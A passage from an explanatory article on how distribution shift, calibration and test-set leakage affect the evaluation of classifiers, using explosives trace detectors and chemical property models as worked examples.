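The last row of the table, the input of 30 from the earlier example, shows how badly this can fail. Its strangeness score as an explosive is practically zero, so it gets the highest possible p-value and counts as an ordinary explosive. If strangeness were instead the distance to the nearest training example with the same label, the input would look strange under both labels, and the procedure would keep neither. Some chemists treat an empty answer like this as a sign that a chemical is outside the applicability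 domain. But Klingspohn and colleagues note that a conformal predictor is more efficient when its score tracks errors more closely, which favours class probabilities over distance.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 18 of the 19 calibration swabs were harmless, the procedure could meet the guarantee overall while omitting the true label for most explosives. Developers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately, if they have enough examples of each.

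Venn-ABERS calibration produces a probability instead of a set of labels. It adds the new input to the calibration set, first as a member of class 0 and then as a member of class 1. Each time it fits a curve that relates the classifier's score to the share of inputs in class 1 and never goes down as the score rises. The two curves give two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, for the new input, and a single estimate combines them:

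p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁)

With p₀ = 0.70 and p₁ = 0.80, the estimate is 0.73. A wide gap between p₀ and p₁ means that few calibration inputs had similar scores. But a narrow gap does not show that the input is familiar, because an input can have a common score and very uncommon descriptors.

### What happens with new kinds of chemical

Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, tested both methods on chemicals that differed from the training data. They used 24 public classification data sets, 21 public data sets with numerical values, and two data sets from the pesticide company Syngenta. One Syngenta set has about 5,000 compounds classified by how long they persist in soil, and the other has about 22,000 with measured log P. The test chemicals either were newer than the training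 chemicals or came from separate clusters of similar structures.

All the models were random forests. The classification models produced Venn-ABERS probabilities, and the models that predicted numerical values produced conformal intervals that should contain the true value 68% of the time. These intervals widen when the trees in the forest disagree, so they can adapt to chemicals that are hard to predict.

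The forest's intervals can still be too narrow for new chemicals, as in one data set on chemicals that block the enzyme COX-2. On a randomly chosen test set, the typical error was 0.74 (in powers of ten), the average interval was 1.35 wide, and 69% of intervals contained the true value. On a test set of separate clusters, the typical error was about a quarter larger, at 0.93. The average interval was also wider, indicating lower confidence, but only by a tenth, at 1.49, and just 61% of intervals contained the true value.

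Hosni and colleagues then asked whether a distance measure could identify the chemicals with misleading intervals. They averaged each chemical's Tanimoto distances to its three nearest training chemicals. They placed a chemical outside the domain if this average was more than about 1.6 standard deviations above the average for the training chemicals. The measure used neither the forest's output nor any answers for the new chemicals.

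The method worked best on Syngenta's log P data, which the team divided into four successive periods. The intervals met the 68% target inside the domain in two periods and came very close in a third, but never met it outside the domain. In the public data sets with numerical values, coverage was lower outside the domain about 75% of the time. Average coverage inside the domain was below 68% in all of these data sets, though several came close.

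The evidence for classification was weaker. The team scored the Venn-ABERS probabilities in five ways on two test sets for each chemical target. In the 12 data sets from ChEMBL, a public database of drug research, the share of targets with worse scores outside the domain ranged from 25% to 92%, depending on the score and the test set. The 25% came from the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, which was no larger outside the domain for 9 of the 12 targets. If distance made no difference, a result at least this unfavourable would occur about 7% of the time, so it may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the gap is larger outside the domain.

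In the other 12 classification data sets, from the US Tox21 toxicity programme, most scores were worse outside the domain, but no difference was statistically significant. Each test set had only 4 to 20 chemicals outside the domain, too few to establish whether scores are really worse there. Hosni and colleagues regard the significant results in the wrong direction, with better performance outside the domain, as statistical flukes. That is plausible for most of them, but they made up 6.8% of all significant results, slightly more than the 5.5% that the procedure should have allowed.

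### Does distance find errors or only unfamiliar inputs?

The same question arises about out-of-distribution detectors in machine learning. Hosni and colleagues found that, by the measure they used, predictions on the log P data were worse outside the domain in every period and by every standard they applied. On the ChEMBL data, predictions were worse outside the domain for 67% to 83% of targets.

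But the rejected predictions were often still useful. Across the public classification data sets, the models ranked active chemicals above inactive ones better than chance in 82% of the cases the team could assess outside the domain, compared with 98% inside. The measure also rejected between 57% and 96% of the newer ChEMBL chemicals, so a company that ignored every rejected prediction would have discarded most of the model's predictions, including many correct ones.

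In the ChEMBL and log P data, moving outside the domain reduced the accuracy of predictions more consistently than it reduced the reliability of uncertainty estimates. We would expect this if confidence falls along with accuracy but does not always fall far enough. Hosni and colleagues report that earlier studies also had mixed results on whether uncertainty estimates get worse for unfamiliar chemicals, partly because the studies used different scores and test sets with different amounts of shift.

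### Whether confidence makes distance redundant

Klingspohn and colleagues conclude that a domain meant to reduce errors must be based on the classifier's confidence. They generally advise training a powerful classifier and relying on its class probability. They keep distance for other purposes, such as noticing that a project has moved into new chemistry. Other chemists have argued that an uncertainty estimate can itself define the applicability domain, which would make a separate distance check unnecessary.

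Hosni and colleagues reply that this assumption is not safe, since the uncertainty estimate depends on the same training and calibration data as the prediction. An earlier comparison on Ames data, *Merging applicability domains for in silico assessment of chemical mutagenicity* (2014), also treats the approaches as complementary. According to that paper, random forests, which look for small molecular fragments, and a nearest-neighbour method pick up different aspects of mutagenicity.

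Much of the disagreement comes from the test sets. When new inputs resemble the training data, confidence is clearly the better measure, and a distance check will mostly discard correct predictions. When they don't, confidence is no longer guaranteed to be reliable, and the class probability can't reveal the problem because it may itself be wrong. A user who doesn't know which situation applies needs a distance check to find out. This supports Hanser's proposal to check first that there is enough similar training data, and then whether the prediction is clear-cut. Hosni and colleagues suggest combining the two checks by treating every prediction outside the domain as having the maximum uncertainty.

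For an explosives detector, the dangerous case is a new explosive that the classifier confidently labels harmless. No confidence threshold will catch this error. Checking the explosive's distance from the training data might, but only if the descriptors preserve whatever makes it unusual.

Developers can also try to restore the guarantee by recalibrating. Hosni and colleagues cite studies in which calibration on more recently tested chemicals partly or fully restored the promised coverage. Another method needs only the new chemicals' structures, not their measured properties, but it restored coverage only partly.

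An airport could do this for the label "harmless" by using several hundred recent checkpoint swabs as the calibration set. Nearly all of these swabs are harmless, so the method would not work for the label "explosive". A detector that alarmed only when the p-value for "harmless" was 1% or less would have a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on average, as long as travellers' belongings stayed much the same.

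## How a mismatch changes the meaning of perfect and poor results

If test samples differ from the inputs a detector receives in the field, a poor detector can get perfect test results and a sound one can fail the test. The result depends on how the difference shifts the histograms of the alarm metric's values for threats and for harmless inputs.

### Three types of distribution shift

Let x be a measurement, such as a spectrum, and y its true class, threat or harmless. We can split the joint distribution of the two in either of two ways:

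p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three types of shift according to which factor changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) |

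Label shift does the least damage to a test result. The threat histogram depends only on p(x | threat) and the harmless one only on p(x | harmless), so neither changes. The probability of detection and the false-alarm rate therefore stay the same, but the share of alarms that are genuine changes. Label shift makes sense for a detector because the substance on the swab produces the spectrum. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), it doesn't make sense for weather forecasts because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain.

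Hodge and colleagues also use the term "label shift" when a new class appears. A new explosive is a new class if the labels are the names of substances. If the only labels are "threat" and "harmless", the new explosive instead changes p(x | threat), which can change the probability of detection.

Covariate shift changes both histograms. By Bayes' theorem,

p_field(x | threat) / p_test(x | threat) = [p_field(x) / p_test(x)] · [p_test(threat) / p_field(threat)]

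So the spectra that are more common in the field get more weight in both the threat histogram and the harmless one. Suppose grease lowers the scores of threats and raises the scores of harmless swabs. If greasy swabs are more common in the field than in the test, the two histograms move closer together.

Hodge and colleagues give several causes of covariate shift, such as using a camera at night after training it by day, or heavier rain than the designers expected. They also include faulty sensors, but a fault often changes p(y | x) as well, the probability of each class given a reading. Suppose harmless swabs score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.8, threats score 8 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. The odds are then about 150,000 to 1 that a score of 3 is harmless. If a fault subtracts 2.5 from every score, the odds are about 500 to 1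 that a score of 3 is a threat.

Under a pure concept shift, the histogram of all scores stays the same, but some inputs move from one class to the other. Attackers can cause nearly the same effect. If one input in 100,000 is a threat, replacing every threat with a new kind changes p(x) by at most one part in 100,000. An airport that monitored its scores would see nothing unusual, even if every threat now scored below the threshold.

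The definition of concept shift also doesn't cover every input. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that p_test(y | x) has no definite value for inputs that never occur in the test population. So if the test contained nothing like a given spectrum, there is no definite answer to whether its meaning has changed.

### A perfect test and a weak field

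The following cases all use a detector that alarms when the metric exceeds 5. The scores are normally distributed, and the figures are invented.

| Case | Population | Mean | Standard deviation | Share that alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, weak field | Test threats | 9 | 1 | 99.997% |
| | Field threats | 6 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Poor test, sound field | Test threats | 5.5 | 1 | 69% |
| | Field threats | 8 | 1 | 99.9% |
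| Rising false alarms | Test harmless inputs | 2 | 0.8 | 0.01% |
| | Field harmless inputs | 3 | 1.2 | 4.8% |

When test threats average 9, the detector has a 99.8% chance of finding all 60. The usual lower bound of 95.1% on the detection rate is then correct for the population the testers sampled, but the detector misses a quarter of the threats in the field. If the testers had sampled 60 threats from the field, the chance of a perfect score would have been about 1 in 38 million.

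The mismatch doesn't show in the size of the scores either. The average test threat scores four standard deviations above the threshold, but this wide margin comes from the same easy samples as the perfect test result. Perhaps the technicians put more explosive on each swab than a bomb-maker would leave on a suitcase.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect of easy samples on medical test results. They took blood samples from randomly chosen residents of a German district and measured in the laboratory how well each sample neutralised the virus, which they used to decide who had antibodies. They evaluated several antibody tests on 856 samples, then removed the 241 with intermediate readings and repeated the evaluation. The table gives the share of truly positive samples that each of four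 tests detected.

| Antibody test | All samples | Clear-cut samples only | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 98.8% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 96% |

Removing the borderline samples was artificial, but it produced figures close to those the developers had published. Developers in early 2020 mostly had blood from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and Einhauser and colleagues think this made the early tests look better than they were. The 95% confidence interval for the Roche nucleoprotein test on clear-cut samples was 98.2% to 100%, which excludes the 93.9% the test achieved on the whole population.

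Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why borderline cases strongly affect a test's accuracy. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. In their simulations, 20% of people had the disease. When the measured trait had a single broad peak across the population, a test detected 85% of the sick and cleared 95% of the healthy. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated peaks, the same kind of test detected 98% and cleared 99%. A study can create that separation by recruiting its patients from a hospital and its healthy people from elsewhere.

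A pure label shift may be unusual in practice. Where a disease is rarer, the people who have it are often less severely ill, so p(x | y) changes along with p(y). Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between how common a condition was and how well a test performed. Traces of explosive also vary continuously, from a visible smear to a few nanograms, so a trace detector could be affected in the same way.

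### A poor test and a sound field

When test threats average 5.5, the detector will probably find 41 or 42 out of 60. An agency that requires 90% detection would reject it. With 41 detections, the testers could say with 95% confidence that the probability of detection is at most about 78%. They would be right for their samples, but the same machine would find 99.9% of threats in the field.

Testers could produce such a result by putting too little explosive on the swabs, using a solvent that weakens the signal, or running the trials on a machine that reads low. They might also use a simulant that copies the properties another type of detector measures but not those this one uses.

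Agencies tend to guard less carefully against underrating a machine than against overrating one. A one-sided lower bound protects buyers from overrated machines but does not guard against underrating. Unlike a perfect result, a poor one includes misses as well as hits, so testers can compare the two groups to look for the reason.

### Harmless inputs that move towards the threshold

In the last case, the false-alarm rate rises from about 0.01% to 4.8%, a factor of roughly 540. The test would rarely reveal even the lower rate, because its 60 blank swabs would produce no false alarms 99.5% of the time. At a checkpoint that takes 5,000 swabs a day, staff would get about 240 false alarms a day instead of the one every two or three days they would expect.

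The false-alarm rate would be 0.6% if only the mean rose from 2 to 3, and also 0.6% if only the standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.2. Together, the two changes produce a rate almost eight times as high, because both move the upper end of the histogram past the threshold.

The distinction helps narrow down the cause. A constant error in the instrument shifts the mean but not the spread, so it can't explain the whole change, though a greater variety of materials on the swabs could. For baggage scanners, the National Academies list causes of both kinds, such as badly positioned bags and the streaks that dense metals leave in an image. They recommend examining the data at different stages of processing to estimate how much each cause contributes.

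### Telling the explanations apart

A surprising result usually has several possible explanations, and the alarm count alone isn't enough to distinguish them. For each pattern, the table gives an observation that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Perfect test | Poor test | More false alarms in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test samples too easy or too hard | Threat scores fall towards the threshold when testers reduce the explosive to field amounts | Threat scores rise well above the threshold when testers increase the explosive to field amounts | Clean blanks still average 2 in the field, and used swabs score higher |
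| Samples outside the training domain | A domain measure rejects the threat samples, or blanks with the same solvent also alarm | A domain measure rejects the missed samples much more often than the detected ones | A domain measure rejects most of the swabs that alarm |
| Instrument offset | Blanks and reference samples score higher than before, by the same amount | Blanks and reference samples score lower than before, by the same amount | Clean blanks average 3 in the field |
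| Wrong threshold | Scores match the training data, but the threshold is so low that blanks alarm too | Scores match the training data, and a lower threshold would catch the threats without false alarms | Field swabs score the same as the test blanks, but the test had too few blanks to reveal the false-alarm rate |

If a detector does badly on samples inside its domain, with field amounts of explosive, a correct instrument and the best available threshold, the detector itself is probably weak.

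The ROC curve helps distinguish a weak detector from one with an offset or a wrong threshold. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that the curve stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. Subtracting 2.5 from every score lowers the average for threats from 8 to 5.5 and the average for harmless swabs from 2 to −0.5. With the threshold still at 5, detection falls from 99.9% to 69%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 restores detection to 99.9% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%.

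A good ROC curve combined with poor detection therefore suggests an offset or a wrong threshold. The blanks can show which it is, since they will average −0.5 if the instrument is reading low and 2 if it isn't. The area under the curve is a risky summary on its own because the offset doesn't change it. Roberts and colleagues recommend also reporting how detection and false alarms change at fixed thresholds.

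Testers can isolate the instrument's effect by measuring the same object twice and changing only the instrument. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, did this with software that finds and measures lung nodules. Each scan had two versions, one sharp and one soft, computed from the same X-ray data. Switching versions changed the measured diameter of 155 nodules by an average of 0.27 millimetres, and 8 of them (5.2%) moved into a different size category, which can alter the recommended follow-up. In a larger set, 12% of the nodules between 6 and 10 millimetres changed category but none of those above 10 millimetres did, because the category limits are at 6 and 8. The effect of a small measurement error therefore depends on how many inputs are near a threshold.

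Soliman argues that a hospital monitoring only the software's outputs may notice that performance has changed but can't tell whether the scanner or the patients changed. The same is true of a checkpoint that only counts alarms. A trace detector vaporises its sample, so testers can't run the same swab through two machines, but they can compare matched swabs from a single batch.

If testers have labelled samples from two populations, they can also work out how much each explanation contributes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in error into three parts. Let P be the old population, Q the new one, and S a "shared" population made up of inputs that are common in both. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the error rates on inputs like x in the two populations, then

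rise in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S means the average over S, and so on. The first bracket measures the effect of having more of the familiar inputs that were already difficult. The second measures the change in error on the same inputs, and the third measures the effect of new or rare inputs.

Suppose a developer and a test agency both try a trace detector on threats, using different mixes of swabs.

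| Swab | Share in developer's data | Share in test campaign | Missed by developer's trials | Missed in test campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Oily | 20% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Wet | 0% | 60% | not tried | 45% |

The overall miss rate is 2.8% for the developer and 30.8% for the agency. The agency's rate is equivalent to a detection rate of roughly 69%, as in the poor test above. Using a shared population of half clean and half oily swabs, we can split the rise of 28 percentage points as follows.

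- Going from the developer's mix to the shared one raises the miss rate from 2.8% to 5.5%, because oily swabs are harder.
- Going from the developer's error rates to the agency's, on the same mix, raises it from 5.5% to 9.5%.
- Adding the wet swabs raises it from 9.5% to 30.8%.

About three-quarters of the rise comes from wet swabs, which the training data didn't contain. If officers always use dry swabs, most of the poor result doesn't apply to them. The 4-point rise on the same kinds of swab is more worrying, because the agency's machine may read low or something unrecorded may differ between the two sets of trials.

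Cai and colleagues developed the method for cases such as a model that predicts who has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had labelled data from both states. An explosives agency can use the method to compare training data with test data, and perhaps to compare false alarms in the test with false alarms in the field. It can't use the method to study misses in the field, because it has no labelled field threats.

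### A bound for any kind of mismatch

We can still put a limit on the damage if we know how different the two threat populations are. Let T be the distribution of test threats and F the distribution of field threats. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs B:

TV(T, F) = max over B of |T(B) − F(B)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Now let A be the set of inputs on which the detector alarms. The probability of detection is T(A) in the test and F(A) in the field. Since A is one of the sets over which we took the maximum, T(A) − F(A) can't exceed the distance. Therefore

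field detection ≥ test detection − TV(T, F)

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states more generally that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. This covers a detector that raises an alarm on the same sample only some of the time.

After 60 alarms in 60 trials, the lower bound on the detection rate in testing is 95.1%. If the distance between the test and field populations is 0.2, the lower bound in the field is only about 75%. More trials would barely help, since even 6,000 alarms in 6,000 trials would raise the field bound to slightly less than 80%. The bound can't be improved much without further information. For example, if 80% of field threats come from the tested population and the other 20% are of a kind the testers never tried, the distance is 0.2 and the detector might miss all of that 20%.

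By the same argument, the field detection rate is at most the test detection rate plus the distance. A detector that finds 69% of test threats could therefore find all field threats if the distance is 0.31 or more.

When the distance is large, the guarantee is usually much too pessimistic. In the perfect-test case, the distance between the two distributions of threat scores is 0.78, so the bound guarantees only 22% detection, but the true figure is 75%. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) attributes this kind of pessimism to the assumption that errors could fall on any set of inputs. The same method is of little use for false alarms. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% would require a distance below 0.01 between the harmless populations, even if the test had no false alarms.

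Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a similar bound on a classifier's overall error. It uses twice the total variation distance, so it would assure only 55% in the example with 60 trials. They note that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, so they replaced it with a divergence that depends only on the sets of inputs where two classifiers of a chosen type could disagree. Developers can estimate this divergence by training a classifier to tell one population's measurements from the other's, which doesn't require labels for threat or harmless.

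Their second bound has the form

field error ≤ test error + ½ · divergence + sampling allowance + λ

where λ is the combined error, on both populations, of the single classifier that does best on the two together. Without labelled field data, developers have to assume that λ is small. The sampling allowance can be large too. For linear classifiers with four descriptors, 1,000 measurements from each population and 95% confidence, it comes to 1.13, so the bound says only that the error rate is below something greater than 100%. With 100,000 measurements from each, the allowance is still 0.14.

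Chen and Xia give a newer bound that stays well defined when field inputs lie outside the test population. They match each test input with nearby field inputs and compare the labels of the matched pairs. Their bound requires a classifier whose output changes gradually with its input, but an alarm decision changes abruptly at the threshold. The comparison also requires labels for both the test and field inputs.

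Nobody has even an unlabelled sample of explosive threats from the field, so experts have to judge the distance between the tested and field threat populations. They may find it easier to judge what share of field threats belongs to the tested population. If they are confident that the share is at least 80%, the distance is at most 0.2, and field detection is at least 80% of 95.1%, or 76%.

### The effect of the mix

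A different bound applies if the test included every kind of field threat and only the proportions were wrong. If no kind is more than k times as common in the field as in the test, the field miss rate is at most k times the test miss rate. With a test miss rate of 4.9% and k = 3, the field miss rate is at most 14.7%.

Testers who know the field proportions can do better. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. The developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. Two testers each run it on 1,000 photographs.

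| Photographs | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Typical of Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would pass the classifier and the other would fail it, though both measured correctly and the classifier was the same. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the relevant accuracy is

(3/7) · 85% + (4/7) · 95% = 90.7%

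Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for each animal. The first tester's weighted figure would be less precise, however, because dogs make up three-sevenths of it and only 100 of the photographs show dogs. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 photographs in the German proportions. About 325 photographs in those proportions would give the same precision.

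Reweighting by class also assumes that the dogs in the test resemble the dogs in Germany. If the testers photographed only Labradors, a correct ratio of dogs to cats won't help.

Even a correctly weighted average can hide a serious weakness. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a hypothetical system that detects people on railway tracks and is required to miss no more than 1 in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the system meets the requirement on average, although it is 200 times as likely to miss someone with dark skin.

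Averages are even less suitable when an opponent controls the mix of cases, because attackers who learn which explosive a detector misses can switch to it. In Lukow and Weatherall's hypothetical campaign, the detector found 85% of all samples but only 4 of 10 for one explosive on one surface. An informed attacker would choose that combination, so the relevant estimate would be 40%.

### The effect of rarity

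The proportion of threats to harmless inputs differs more between test and field than any other proportion. Testers might use 60 of each, while an airport may see one threat in 100,000 inputs or far fewer. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem says that

odds that an alarm is genuine = (P_d / P_f) · π / (1 − π)

where π is again the share of inputs that are threats. With 95% detection (P_d) and 1% false alarms (P_f), the first factor is 95. In a test with equal numbers of threats and harmless inputs, the odds are 95 to 1, so 99% of alarms are genuine. If one input in 100,000 is a threat, about one alarm in 1,050 is genuine. This is a pure label shift, since the detector responds to each kind of input exactly as it did in the test.

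The National Research Council observes that passengers already tolerate metal detectors, even though most of the alarms come from metal objects that aren't weapons. It cautions that the public may be less patient with explosives detectors.

Rarity also changes the meaning of the probabilities that a classifier reports. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of threats and harmless samples, its reported odds assume that half of all inputs are threats. Under a label shift, we can correct them:

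field odds = reported odds · [π_field / (1 − π_field)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

A reported probability of 99.9% corresponds to odds of 999 to 1. If one swab in 100,000 is a threat, correcting for that rate lowers the odds to about 1 to 100, so a swab that the classifier reports as a threat with 99.9% probability is harmless about 99 times in 100.

An error in the false-alarm rate matters especially when threats are rare. The detector with the perfect test is an example, if the harmless swabs also shift as in the table of cases. With one threat in 100,000 swabs, about one alarm in 10 would be genuine under the test distributions, but only one in 6,400 under the field distributions. Almost all of the difference comes from the harmless swabs, because detection fell by only a quarter while the false-alarm rate rose about 540-fold.

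## Test sets that resemble the training data too closely

Developers with a single collection of data usually set part of it aside as a test set. The classifier never trained on those inputs, but it may have trained on near-copies of them, a problem machine-learning researchers call leakage. Suppose a technician records five spectra from each sample, and the developer sends a random fifth of all the spectra to the test set. For each test spectrum, the training data will include at least one other spectrum from the same sample unless all four others also landed in the test set, which happens about once in 625 cases. A program that found the most similar training spectrum and copied its label could get almost every answer right without any general rule for identifying explosives.

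Unrelated samples can also be near-copies if a laboratory measured them together. Picone (2026) explains in *Integrating Metabolomics and Machine Learning for Advanced Chemical Detection* that samples tend to resemble others from the same batch more than those from other batches, whatever their origin, because calibration, reagents and room conditions vary slightly. If a laboratory runs all its explosives on Monday and all its blanks on Tuesday, a classifier can get a perfect score by telling the days apart. A random split won't reveal this, because the training and test sets will both contain samples from both days. The developer would need to test the classifier on explosives and blanks from a third day.

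### Four ways to divide a set of molecules

Drug chemists tend to make molecules in series, changing one part of a promising structure at a time, so a large data set may contain only a few basic designs. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes an early sign of this problem, the Kubinyi paradox, in which the QSAR models with the best cross-validation scores did worst on new molecules. In cross-validation, each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. The models had learned about a few series, but the new molecules belonged to others.

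Chemists have since tried to make the test harder by changing how they divide the data. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods.

| Split | Rule |
|---|---|
| Random | Chance decides where each molecule goes, typically with 80% in the training set |
| Scaffold | Strip each molecule down to its rings and the chains that link them; molecules with the same core (scaffold) stay together |
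| Cluster | Group molecules with similar fingerprints; each group stays together |
| Time-ordered | Earlier molecules form the training set and later ones the test set |

Cluster splits differ in how they group molecules. Butina clustering repeatedly picks the molecule with the most closely similar molecules and groups it with them. The UMAP method first compresses the fingerprints, typically to two dimensions, and then clusters the resulting points.

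A scaffold split can put very similar molecules in both the training and test sets. Practical Cheminformatics' *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024) shows two molecules that differ by a single atom and have a Tanimoto similarity of 0.66, but have different scaffolds. If one is in the training set, predicting the properties of the other is trivial.

### How much the split changes the score

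We can judge a split by comparing its score with how well the model later predicts new molecules. Sheridan (2013) made this comparison using R², the share of variation that a model explains. The evidence came from large data sets at the drug company Merck, according to *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS*. The time-ordered split gave the R² closest to the later value. The R² was too high with a random split and too low with a split that held out whole classes of similar molecules. Sheridan recommended using time-ordered splits alongside random ones.

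Recent benchmarks show that using a scaffold split instead of a random split may change the score very little. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), which predicts which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, the best model's area under the ROC curve was 0.972 with random splits and 0.959 with scaffold splits. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) reports a similarly small drop, from 0.854 to 0.832, for molecules tested against HIV.

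The size of the effect depends on the property being predicted. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), switching from random to scaffold splits raised the typical error of a fingerprint model by 38% for solubility in water but only 4% for lipophilicity, the preference for fat over water. These figures are averages over just three random and three scaffold splits.

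In *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, Almendra and Falcao (2026) compared random and time-ordered tests on 14 public data sets. Their models predicted whether a molecule acts strongly on a particular human protein. The team also tried removing every test molecule that had a close relative in the training set (a Tanimoto similarity of 0.60 or more). The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

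| Test set | Median similarity to nearest training molecule | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Random, without close relatives | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Most recently published | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Most recently published, without close relatives | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Cross-validation within the training data had given an MCC of about 0.75 for the random split and 0.73 for the time-ordered one, so it did not predict the fall to 0.19. About 86% of the randomly chosen test molecules had a close relative in the training set, compared with 9% of the most recent ones.

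Part of the drop in MCC from 0.72 to 0.48 comes from a change in the mix of classes. Removing close relatives also cut the share of strongly active molecules in the test sets from 40% to 19%, and the MCC falls when one class becomes rarer. A classifier that gets 86% of each class right would score about 0.71 on the first mix and 0.63 on the second. The larger drop for recent molecules is harder to explain this way, because the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the mix, also fell, from 0.93 to 0.70.

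Almendra and Falcao conclude that new structures alone don't explain why recent molecules are so hard to predict, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. The recent molecules were much further from the training data than the random ones that remained after filtering (0.29 against 0.47), so greater distance could account for some or all of the difference. Their finding that four standard types of classifier all did much worse on recent molecules is more secure.

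### Which split best predicts later use

Time-ordered splits imitate how drug companies use their models, but public data sets seldom record when a project made each molecule. Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) had these dates for 138 drug projects at Novartis. In *SIMPD*, they used time-ordered splits as the standard for judging random splits and "neighbour splits", which test a model on the molecules with the fewest close relatives. Random splits usually gave scores that were too high, and neighbour splits tended to give ones that were too low.

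A time-ordered split often falls between the two because chemists design new molecules using what they learned from earlier ones. The later molecules in the Novartis projects tended to be larger, more polar and harder to make, but they came from the same search. A test set that excludes every molecule related to the training data is therefore harder than the task the model will face. Landrum and colleagues warn that such a test can lead a company to reject a useful model.

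Holding out a whole cluster also puts the tested model at a disadvantage. Developers normally retrain on all their data before using a model, so the final version will have learned from that cluster too.

But removing relatives does not always make a test too harsh. For some Novartis projects, even the neighbour split gave a higher score than the time-ordered split, including projects where the model did reasonably well on later molecules.

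Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, argue for harder tests. They used 33,118 molecules that a US cancer programme had tested on 60 tumour cell lines. UMAP splits were the most difficult, followed by Butina splits, then scaffold splits, with random splits only slightly easier than scaffold splits. In a comment on the Practical Cheminformatics post, a member of the team reported that 46% of the molecules the best model picked as likely to be potent were potent with a Butina split, compared with 12% with a UMAP split. The share was lower still in the team's unpublished laboratory tests on two other cell lines.

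Guo and colleagues are concerned with screening catalogues of billions of molecules, which contain far more scaffolds than any training set. Landrum and colleagues have in mind a chemist who is improving one drug candidate and mostly works with similar molecules. A cluster split can be about right for screening but too harsh for improving a single candidate.

An easy test that inflates scores might still identify the best method, but Guo's team warns in its comment that choosing models by their scaffold-split results is likely to lead to worse choices for real screening. In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, methods for choosing molecules ranked almost the same under random and scaffold splits, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But if both tests use molecules close to the training data, this agreement is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on molecules far from it.

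### Detectors tested on familiar explosives, people and places

In *Detecting shielded explosives by coupling prompt gamma neutron activation analysis*, Hossny, Hossny and colleagues (2020) tested their classifier on explosives that they had left out of training entirely. Their technique fires neutrons at a bag and measures the gamma rays that come back, whose energies depend on the elements inside. Four neural networks estimate the proportions of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and the classifier uses these to decide whether the material is explosive. The team simulated 1,478 samples, including 22 explosives, many of them behind shields such as lead, water or plastic.

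Each of 11 runs excluded two explosives from development. Accuracy averaged 95% on samples of the other 20 explosives and harmless materials, but the same explosives appeared in both the training and test data, behind different shields. On the two excluded explosives and 50 new harmless samples, accuracy averaged 80% and ranged from 65% to 95%.

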